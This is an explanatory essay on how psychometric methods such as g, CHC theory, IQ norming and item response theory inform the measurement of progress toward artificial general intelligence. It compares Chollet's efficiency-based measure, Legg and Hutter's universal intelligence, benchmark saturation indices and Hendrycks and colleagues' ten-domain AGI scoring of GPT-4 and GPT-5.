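# Psychometric measurement of progress toward artificial general intelligence, and the choice of a feedback signal

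## How human intelligence tests turn answers into scores

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits from answers to tests. Psychologists developed it largely to sort schoolchildren and army recruits. AI researchers have begun to borrow its methods because they need to compare the general capability of systems that do well on different tests, such as one that writes better programs and another that is better at visual puzzles. Researchers working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, could use this comparison as a feedback signal, a measurement for judging whether a change to a system was progress and deciding what to try next. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that deliberate progress depends on having a feedback signal.

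The raw material is the same for people and machines. It is a table with one row per test-taker and one column per question or test, which psychometricians call a response matrix. This one is invented, with scores in percent:

| | Programming | Medical exam | Visual puzzles | Web errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 82 | 91 | 30 | 45 |
| System B | 64 | 90 | 58 | 52 |
| System C | 40 | 89 | 21 | not tested |

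System B averages 66 over the four tests and System A averages 62. Without the visual puzzles, A leads by 73 to 69. Both sets of averages are correct, but the ranking depends on which tests someone chose to include, and the table alone is not enough to determine which choice is right.

Real matrices are larger and messier. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* describes two. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 fields, has 48 models and 12,257 questions. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of its cells hold a result because the older models ran on earlier, shorter versions of the problem set. The gaps therefore fall mostly on the weaker models. The meaning of a row can also be unclear. When a test requires a long series of actions, the test-taker is a model together with its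 harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions, so a good score partly reflects the harness.

### Spearman, Binet and the general factor

The first people who tried to measure intelligence tested the senses. Francis Galton set up a laboratory in 1888 to measure how well visitors saw and heard, on the theory that people with sharper senses were more intelligent. According to Minton's (1998) introduction to Binet and Simon's 1905 paper, psychologists had mostly abandoned this approach by 1901, after American studies found no relation between the sharpness of students' senses and their grades.

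The English psychologist Charles Spearman thought that poor testing had hidden the relation. He tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at an expensive preparatory school, and compared the results with their school marks. His 1904 paper, *General Intelligence*, contains a table of correlations for the preparatory school. A correlation of 0 means that standing on one test does not help predict standing on another, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts it exactly.

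| | French | English | Mathematics | Telling tones apart | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Telling tones apart | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. A boy who did well in classics (Latin and Greek) tended to do well in mathematics and at hearing which of two nearly identical notes was higher. With few exceptions, the correlations also shrink toward the right and the bottom of the table, as expected if all six activities draw on one common source and classics draws on it most. Spearman concluded that such a source exists. Psychologists now call it the g factor, the single latent variable that summarises the correlations. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from patterns in test results rather than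 observe directly.

Spearman's main correlation came from only 22 boys at a small school, and he wrote that the law needed "a much vaster corroborative basis". Later studies provided one by confirming that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding now known as the positive manifold. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen writes that the general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test.

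Alfred Binet's purpose in testing was more practical. In 1904 the French government appointed him to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up, and in 1905 he and the physician Théodore Simon published thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. They ranged from following a lighted match with the head to explaining the difference between words such as boredom and weariness. For the 1908 revision, Binet and Simon sorted the tests by age, placing a test at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. As Minton explains, a six-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old then had a "mental level" of eight. Binet had produced a usable single score, and Spearman's correlations gave a reason to think that such a score could stand for many different tests.

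Researchers still disagree about what g is. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, separates psychometric g, a factor that statisticians extract from test scores, from theoretical g, whatever mechanism in the brain produces that factor. Nobody has identified the mechanism, and there may not be a single one. If the mind has many small abilities and each test requires a different handful of them, scores on tests that share abilities will correlate, and a general factor will appear in the statistics even though no single mechanism produces it. Stern (2017), in *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, points out that the existing data fit both accounts.

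The strength of g also depends on who takes the tests, so a general factor found in one population may be stronger or weaker in another. Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, analysed two samples of 4,470 and 3,891 American pupils. General ability had a relatively stronger effect on mathematics among pupils of low general ability than among average or high scorers, for whom narrower abilities mattered more.

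### The hierarchy of abilities

If g explains 30 to 70% of the variation on a test, the remaining 30 to 70% is partly specific to that test and partly shared by a family of similar tests. The leading classification of these families is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. John Carroll, one of the three psychologists it is named after, did the largest part of the sorting by reanalysing 460 sets of test correlations from almost a century of research.

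CHC theory has three levels. General ability, or g, is at the top. The middle level has about eight broad abilities, which Niileksela and colleagues list as fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, working memory, learning efficiency, retrieval fluency, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words or remembering which items belong together. The theory combines the work of Carroll and John Horn, who agreed less than the shared label suggests. McGrew, who worked with both, compares the union of their theories to an arranged marriage, brokered in 1999 for the convenience of test publishers. Carroll kept g at the top of his model, while Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction and left it out. Their lists of broad abilities were much more similar.

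Two of the broad abilities matter most for AI. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve new problems without a learned method. A typical test shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker must find the rule that completes it. Crystallized ability, which CHC theory calls comprehension-knowledge, is the capacity to use what one has learned. A vocabulary test is the standard example of a test for it. The two abilities correlate highly in people, though Kyllonen notes that fluid ability peaks at an earlier age.

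The correlation lets examiners infer something about a person's general ability from their skill at a particular task. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a strong human player must have had the general ability to learn it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a chess program, which may have reached the same level in a quite different way and be unable to learn anything else. Tests of machines must therefore distinguish skill, which is performance on one known task, from ability, which lets a system do well across many tasks, including new ones.

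### Reliability, validity and norms

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same people retake a test, and psychometricians usually express it as a correlation. A score is of little use if it would have come out differently on another day. Spearman showed that unreliable measurement can also make two sets of scores look less related than they are. He had a man shoot at a target marked with numbered bands, aiming at a set series of numbers, and then repeat the series. The man's two sets of hits correlated at 0.74. A woman did the same, and her two sets correlated at only 0.36. Her hits correlated with his at 0.52, although both had aimed at the same series and the true correlation was therefore 1. Spearman recovered the true value by dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36, which is also 0.52.

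Modern intelligence tests can produce highly consistent scores. Niileksela and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.97 for the general score on the Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used American battery. At a reliability of 0.96, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error in one person's score is 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3 points.

A test can be reliable without being valid. An examiner might measure very precisely how well children tell two weights apart and learn almost nothing about their schoolwork. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014, chapter *Validity*), issued jointly by three American professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By this definition, no test is valid in itself. Interpreting a score as both a description of what a child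 can do now and a forecast of later success requires separate evidence for each interpretation.

The last step is norming, which turns raw scores into ranks by comparing them with the scores of a representative sample. Binet and Simon's 1908 age levels were based on about 200 children, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. The Woodcock-Johnson publishers recruited a sample of thousands that matched the United States population on sex, ethnicity, region, parents' education and several other characteristics.

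### What an IQ score is

The intelligence quotient began as a real quotient. The German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so the six-year-old who performs like an eight-year-old has an IQ of 8 ÷ 6 × 100 = 133. The formula breaks down in adolescence, when average scores level off while birthdays continue, and everyone's IQ would start to fall. American psychologists therefore replaced it with a comparison between people of the same age, which test-makers still use:

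IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations a person's raw score is above or below the average for their age group. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around that average. Suppose people of a certain age get 50 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who gets 62 right is 12 questions above the average, so z = 2 and the IQ is 130. Test-makers fit the scores to a bell curve, on which 16% of people score above 115, 2.3% above 130, and about 0.13% above 145.

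So an IQ is a rank among people, not an amount of intelligence. A person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, just as a runner who finishes third is not three times slower than the winner. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions, and if the whole population improved equally, new norms would put the average back at 100.

Ranks also become uninformative at the top. When Spearman ranked his schoolboys, he noticed that the top boy could not show his full ability "by want of competitors". Larger samples only move the problem to higher scores. Among 3,891 test-takers, the size of the later Woodcock-Johnson school sample, one would expect about five to have an IQ of 145 or more, and probably none to reach 160. Any score that high is extrapolated from the shape of the curve.

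### AI benchmarks and saturation

Psychometricians use two main tools to learn more from a response matrix than an average shows. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests by a few latent variables, as g explains those in Spearman's table. Item response theory (IRT) models the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly, based on their ability and properties of the question such as its difficulty.

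In AI, the columns of the matrix come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run and give every team the same questions. Chollet criticizes how the field uses them but credits them with driving much of its progress. Most benchmarks have no norms, so a score of 82% on a programming benchmark is just the share of its problems that a system solved, and its meaning depends on how hard those problems are.

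Benchmarks also become saturated over time, which means the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. In the invented table at the start, the three systems scored 91, 90 and 89 on the medical exam, so that column barely separates them. HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021, is a well-known example of a saturated benchmark.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose an index of benchmark saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap that chance alone could easily produce, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is indistinguishable from noise and close to 0 when the gap is clear. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the comparison, they calculate the noise from the square root of the number of questions.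 Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%. The 400 questions count as 20, so the expected noise is 7.5 percentage points. R is then 0.27 and the index is 0.93, in the band they label very high.

On this index, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on the square root. Counting all 400 questions instead lowers the noise in the example to 1.7 points and the index to 0.24, which is in the low band. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch across their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also flags benchmarks where the leading models score close together but well below the maximum, which they call stagnation. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than their count of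 saturated ones.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, but the questions were secret in only four of the 60 benchmarks, which is too few to conclude much.

If a benchmark is a valid test of some task and every leading system scores near the top, the systems can probably do the task. But saturation can also come from faults in the test. SWE-bench Verified asks systems to fix bugs in real software. OpenAI found that the benchmark's automatic checks for many frequently failed tasks rejected solutions that worked, so scores could level off for reasons unrelated to ability. The usual remedy is to add new and harder questions, but Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this year's scores are then no longer directly comparable with last year's unless somebody works out how the two sets of questions relate.

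## What a measure must do before it can guide AI research

Harder questions can keep a benchmark from saturating, but they don't establish what a higher score means. Chollet regards this as an obstacle to research, because some changes that make a system more general have no immediate use, and researchers will drop them unless a measure shows that they were progress. The measure must allow comparisons between systems, and between systems and people. In the Turing test, a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Chollet thinks this test cannot support such comparisons, because its judges have no definition of intelligence and no fixed procedure. Legg and Veness had already argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress toward generally intelligent machines until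 they had a more precise definition of intelligence. Chollet disagrees with them about what the definition should contain.

### Skill that developers can buy

In the 1970s many researchers expected that a machine would need the whole range of human reasoning to play chess well. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computing pioneer, listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities people use to play it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of these abilities. It relied on built-in chess knowledge and a search through possible moves. As Chollet notes, neither the machine nor the method was of much use outside similar board games.

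In Chollet's terms, the engineers had "bought" the skill with priors, meaning what a system knows about a task before it starts learning. Developers can also "buy" skill with experience, the information a system takes in while learning. His example is a lookup table that stores many situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough rows, it can play any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but the extra rows don't make it better at a different game.

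OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the team game Dota 2, learned from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. Someone who wants a chess machine should look at its chess results. Those results mislead only when researchers treat them as evidence about tasks nobody prepared the system for. For such tasks, he wants to measure developer-aware generalization, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Suppose an engineer studies 500 puzzles, works out the rules and writes them into a program, which then solves the same 500 puzzles. This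 would count as generalization by the usual standard in machine learning, because the program had not seen the puzzles before. It would not count as developer-aware generalization, because the engineer had.

A benchmark with many tasks has the same weakness if developers know all the tasks in advance. They can prepare a system for each task separately, which gives it more skills without necessarily making it more general.

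Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalization. A program that recognizes cats in new photographs generalizes locally, because the task stays the same. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalize broadly, across a whole field of activity. Extreme generalization extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He matches the three degrees, in ascending order, to the three levels of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy.

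### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks. In schematic form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The last three terms depend on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. For each task, Chollet takes the shortest program that performs the task well enough, here called the solution, and expresses the other quantities as fractions of the solution's length.

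Priors are the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies, from 0 to 1. Experience is the sum, over all training steps, of the relevant information that is new to the system at each step. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information several times, and each repetition counts until the system has absorbed it.

Generalization difficulty, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution still missing once one has the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Part of the solution can be missing because that program may fail on new cases. Suppose the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". One of the simplest programs that fit them answers "true" for every number above zero. It fails on the test point −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer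 program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Chollet concludes that the shortest summary of the past is not enough to prepare for an uncertain future.

The following invented systems have all reached the same skill at one task:

| | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
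|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| System B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| System C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

System A scores 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.0, and System B scores 1 × 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. B's score is a quarter of A's because it needed four times as much information. System C, like a chess program whose engineers supplied the whole solution, had nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty is 0 and so is its score. An ordinary skill test would have given all three systems the same score.

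The full formula also weights each task by the value the evaluator places on it and accounts for the different courses of training a system might receive. A system that masters a task after only some of these courses scores lower than one that masters it after all of them.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because algorithmic complexity is not computable. To show that a program is the shortest possible, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell these apart. The shortest program anyone has found gives an upper limit on complexity, but generalization difficulty is a ratio of two complexities. If both estimates are too high by unknown amounts, the ratio can be too high or too low.

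### What a benchmark can control

Chollet turned the definition into a list of requirements for an ideal benchmark. Test designers can satisfy parts of most of them.

| Requirement | What designers can do | What they cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| State the scope and show what scores predict | Compare scores with success at real tasks | That the relation will hold for later systems |
| Give reproducible results | Repeat the test in several laboratories | Little, if the test is large enough |
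| Use tasks unknown to systems and developers | Write new tasks and keep them secret | That nothing similar was in the training data |
| State how much generalization the tasks demand | Describe it in words, or estimate it from people's results | An exact figure |
| Control experience | Supply a few fixed examples and avoid tasks that software can generate endlessly | A measure of what earlier training contributed |
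| List all the priors that the test assumes | Use only knowledge that people seem to be born with | A complete list, since psychologists still debate it |
| Be fair to people and machines | Avoid language and learned symbols, and allow only a human amount of practice | Identical priors |

Chollet tried to follow this list in his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), but acknowledged that its first version fell short. He had not quantified how much generalization its tasks required or shown that scores predicted anything else, and he was unsure that he had captured innate human knowledge correctly.

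His advice for comparing two systems is more practical than the formula, which is impossible to calculate. The evaluator chooses tasks that both systems can learn, sets a level of skill that both can reach, and ensures that they start with similar priors. Only experience then varies, and the system that needs less of it is the more intelligent one. Similar priors are the hardest condition to meet, particularly if one system has already learned from much of the public internet.

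### Universal intelligence

A very different definition came from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards, such as a game. Their measure covers every environment that a computer program can describe:

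Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the environments are built so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, so each additional bit halves its weight. The sum runs over all environments.

Suppose two agents each earn reward in only one environment. The first earns the full reward in a game that takes 20 bits to describe, so it scores 1 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.000001. The second earns a tenth of the reward in a 3-bit environment, so it scores 0.1 ÷ 2³ = 0.0125, more than 13,000 times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a simple program that records which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. The simple program can exploit elementary patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play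 chess.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but hardly anyone would choose it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

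The weights also make the measure narrower than it looks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The score therefore barely reflects performance in complicated environments, where one might most want to compare advanced systems.

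A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Changing this reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor if the machines were simple. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none, and choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. With other weights, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

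Leike and Hutter regard such reference machines as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to pick out a natural one. The proof therefore leaves open whether every sensible choice of machine gives absurd rankings. It does show that the formula gives no ranking until somebody chooses a machine, and the mathematics does not determine which one to choose.

The agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter also show that a lookup table of AIXI's first moves can come as close to that score as one likes, provided that the table is long enough and later rewards count for less and less. The same table would score close to zero on Chollet's measure, because someone put the answers in beforehand. Legg and Hutter's measure does give credit for learning quickly, since an agent that learns sooner collects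 more reward, but it makes no deduction for what an agent knew at the start.

Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), also defends leaving out computing power. It argues that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Chollet leaves computing power out of his main formula too, though he suggests that evaluators could add it, along with time, energy and risk.

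### Universal psychometrics

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not take people as its standard, but they aimed for tests that someone could administer. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2022) describe universal psychometrics as the measurement of cognitive abilities throughout the "machine kingdom", which includes any individual or group, artificial, biological or mixed. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), a universal test should work without prior knowledge of the test-taker, adjust its difficulty and speed as it goes, and give a usable score whenever the examiner stops it, with more time producing a more reliable score.

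The task must stay the same for every test-taker, but the interface may change. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) describe a woman with locked-in syndrome whom doctors believed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. An ordinary test would have recorded no intelligence, because she could not have used its interface. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. For a language model, the harness provides much of the interface, so the same condition applies to it.

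In ordinary psychometrics, a question is hard if few people answer it correctly. Universal psychometrics needs a standard of difficulty that does not depend on people. An early example is the C-test, which uses letter series and calculates the difficulty of each from the program that generates it, using a computable version of complexity that accounts for running time. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, has a difficulty of 12 and continues with g. In preliminary trials, people did worse on series with higher calculated difficulty, and their results correlated with their IQ scores. This supports the calculation for people, but it does not establish that the series measure intelligence in machines. *AI Evaluation* reports that a simple program from 2003 could pass IQ tests without being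 intelligent, which ended this line of work as a general test for machines.

The researchers later built a prototype of an interactive universal test and gave the same exercises to people and some standard learning algorithms, using a different interface for each. People did not clearly outperform the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo offer several explanations, including that the patterns were too simple and that the prototype did not adapt to the test-taker. They concede that it did not measure intelligence properly, though they still consider it universal. A test that can be given to everyone is therefore not necessarily valid.

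### Does a measure need a human scope?

Chollet rejects both universal projects. He argues that any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks that matter to people.

He compares intelligence with physical fitness. If examiners tested many people at sprinting, marathon running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, he would expect the results to correlate and yield a general factor of fitness much like g. But a very fit person still could not survive on Venus or at the bottom of the ocean, so the factor would be general only across things human bodies can do. Similarly, g comes from tests made up entirely of tasks people can perform.

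One of his examples of mental limits is that people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Another is that people solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. The theorem does not directly refute Legg and Hutter's measure, which weights environments by simplicity and, as *AI Evaluation* notes, thereby avoids it. But choosing unequal weights means deciding which environments matter, and Leike and Hutter's proof shows how much can depend on that decision. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore also has a scope,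 set by the choice of reference machine. Chollet has the better argument on this point, and his own formula makes the choice visible by including the value of each task.

Chollet accepts that some systems could one day handle a wider range of tasks than people do, but a test built only from human tasks could not detect this. He also says that the value of each task is subjective, so two laboratories with different lists of valuable tasks could rank the same systems differently without either being wrong.

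### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They find three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that systems should be good at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that intelligence is a real property that explains the results. They keep only the first assumption.

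As part of their case, they compared language models and found that those that did better on ARC tests were not necessarily better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or at practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to treat one puzzle test as a summary of everything a model can do. It is weaker evidence that the puzzles measure nothing real, because people may prefer an answer for its style, for example, and a test of learning new rules need not predict how well a model performs familiar work.

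Their other argument uses three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for the best average over all three sports. Another prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third assumes that a hidden "athletic intelligence" produces all the results, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that no finite set of numbers could represent it. That conclusion does not follow from their definitions, because the robot's three scores would be such a set. They are right on the more modest point that one can average performance over many tasks without assuming that a single ability produces it.

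However, they define generality in two ways that can conflict. One definition is average performance over a specified distribution of tasks. The other arranges tasks by difficulty, measures how widely a system's successes are spread along that scale, and takes 1 divided by the spread, so a narrow spread means high generality. Suppose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 4. System D solves everything up to 1 and nothing harder, while System E solves everything up to 4.

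| | Average performance | Spread of successes | 1 ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| System D | 0.25 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| System E | 1.00 | 2.31 | 0.43 |

E can do everything that D can and much more, yet D scores eight times as high for generality under the second definition. The spread carries information that an average loses, because two systems with the same average may fail at different tasks. But a laboratory that tried to maximise only 1 ÷ spread could improve its score by making the system fail earlier.

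Average performance avoids this problem and is easy to estimate. Dhar and colleagues calculate that averaging over 100 independent tasks cuts the error to about a tenth of what a single task would give. Someone still has to specify the distribution of tasks, which again raises the question of scope. Average performance also does not control for priors or experience, so developers can raise it by supplying more of either.

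### Steering, tracking and setting limits

Whether a measure should count skill that comes from more examples of the test depends on what the measure is for. Chollet wants to guide research, where a team has to decide which of two changes to pursue. The team needs to know whether an improvement came from a better way of learning or from more examples of the test, because only the better way of learning is likely to help with the next task. The measure has to distinguish the systems the team is comparing now, but its scores don't need to mean much to anyone else or in five years' time.

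Tracking progress in AI requires a scale that stays comparable over many years. *AI Evaluation* lists dates at which machines overtook people, such as the nineteenth century for calculation, the 1940s for cryptography and the 1990s for chess. But no single system could do all of these things, and no existing method could establish whether the AI of 2014 was more intelligent than that of earlier decades. Competitions can keep old entrants so that new ones face constant opponents, although developers may then tune their systems to beat the old ones. The scale also needs to measure skill itself, because a system that can do useful work affects the world even if it learned inefficiently.

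A company or government might also use a score to trigger limits, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any system above a certain level. A score that is too high would then delay a harmless system, while one that is too low would let a dangerous system avoid the safeguards. Developers may also gain from a low score, and any measure can become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

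Efficiency would be a poor basis for such limits. Suppose System B from the earlier table trains for longer, so that its skill rises from 1 to 1.5 and its experience from 1.4 to 3.0, while the other terms stay the same. Its score on Chollet's formula falls from 0.5 to 1.5 × 0.8 ÷ 3.2 = 0.375. A research team could reasonably conclude that the system's way of learning had not improved. But a regulator who prohibited systems scoring above 0.4 would have allowed System B only after the extra training had made it more skilled.

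## Choosing which abilities to test

Whatever a score is for, researchers have to decide which abilities it covers. They can borrow a list from human psychology or build one for machines. Borrowing is quicker, since psychologists have already classified human abilities and written tests for most of them, and it makes machines easier to compare with people. But a list made for people may group a machine's abilities incorrectly.

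A list of abilities to test in machines could start from the work people want them to do. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) describes a wastewater engineer in Turkey who drew on 20 years of experience to write a benchmark after fatal accidents in which people had not followed safety protocols. A test like this measures something useful, but there are thousands of occupations, and success on the tests for some is weak evidence of performance in the rest. Two prominent proposals, published in October 2025 and March 2026, start from human abilities instead.

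### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as capable as a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and its level at each. It uses a list of human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The list comes from CHC theory, and McGrew co-wrote the paper. Eight of the list's ten domains match the broad abilities that Niileksela and colleagues list. The other two are mathematics, and reading and writing, which longer versions of the theory also include.

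Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
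| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
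| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks come from tests that psychologists give to people. The card-sorting task, for instance, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted others to how machines succeed and fail. One task for auditory working memory is to say a sentence and then repeat it as a question in a deeper voice. Four of the ten points for memory retrieval depend on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. For example, an examiner might ask what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one.

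Hendrycks and colleagues describe a task for each narrow ability and give some examples, and a grader then decides whether the system can do the task. The test has no fixed set of questions and no automatic scoring. The grader may use existing benchmarks, but a high score on one usually isn't enough, because a system can do well on a particular set of questions without mastering the task. This approach makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test and lets graders switch to better benchmarks as they appear.

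The disadvantage is that two graders can give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgments are reasonable. Such disagreements hardly matter for the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they would matter a great deal to a research team checking whether last month's change had improved its system by two points.

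GPT-5 gained most over GPT-4 in on-the-spot reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6) and auditory processing (6). Part of the increase came from new kinds of input, because the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not handle images or sound. Their website for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the figures date from 2025 and don't describe current systems.

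### The missing long-term memory

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Using the models did not change the knowledge they had stored during training. Within a conversation, a model could draw on everything in its context window, which is the material it can take in at once, but it carried nothing over to a new conversation. A model could therefore recall the beginning of a long document while answering questions about it, but have no memory of the document in a new conversation the next day.

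Hendrycks and colleagues call attempts to get around such gaps "capability contortions". Developers can put weeks of notes into a very long context window, or have a model search a database for facts it cannot recall reliably. The system then appears to have a memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They also don't consider searching a database a substitute for learning from experience.

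In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that only memory storage needed a breakthrough and expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps. The breakthrough they had in mind was on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, smaller than a complete change of approach. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

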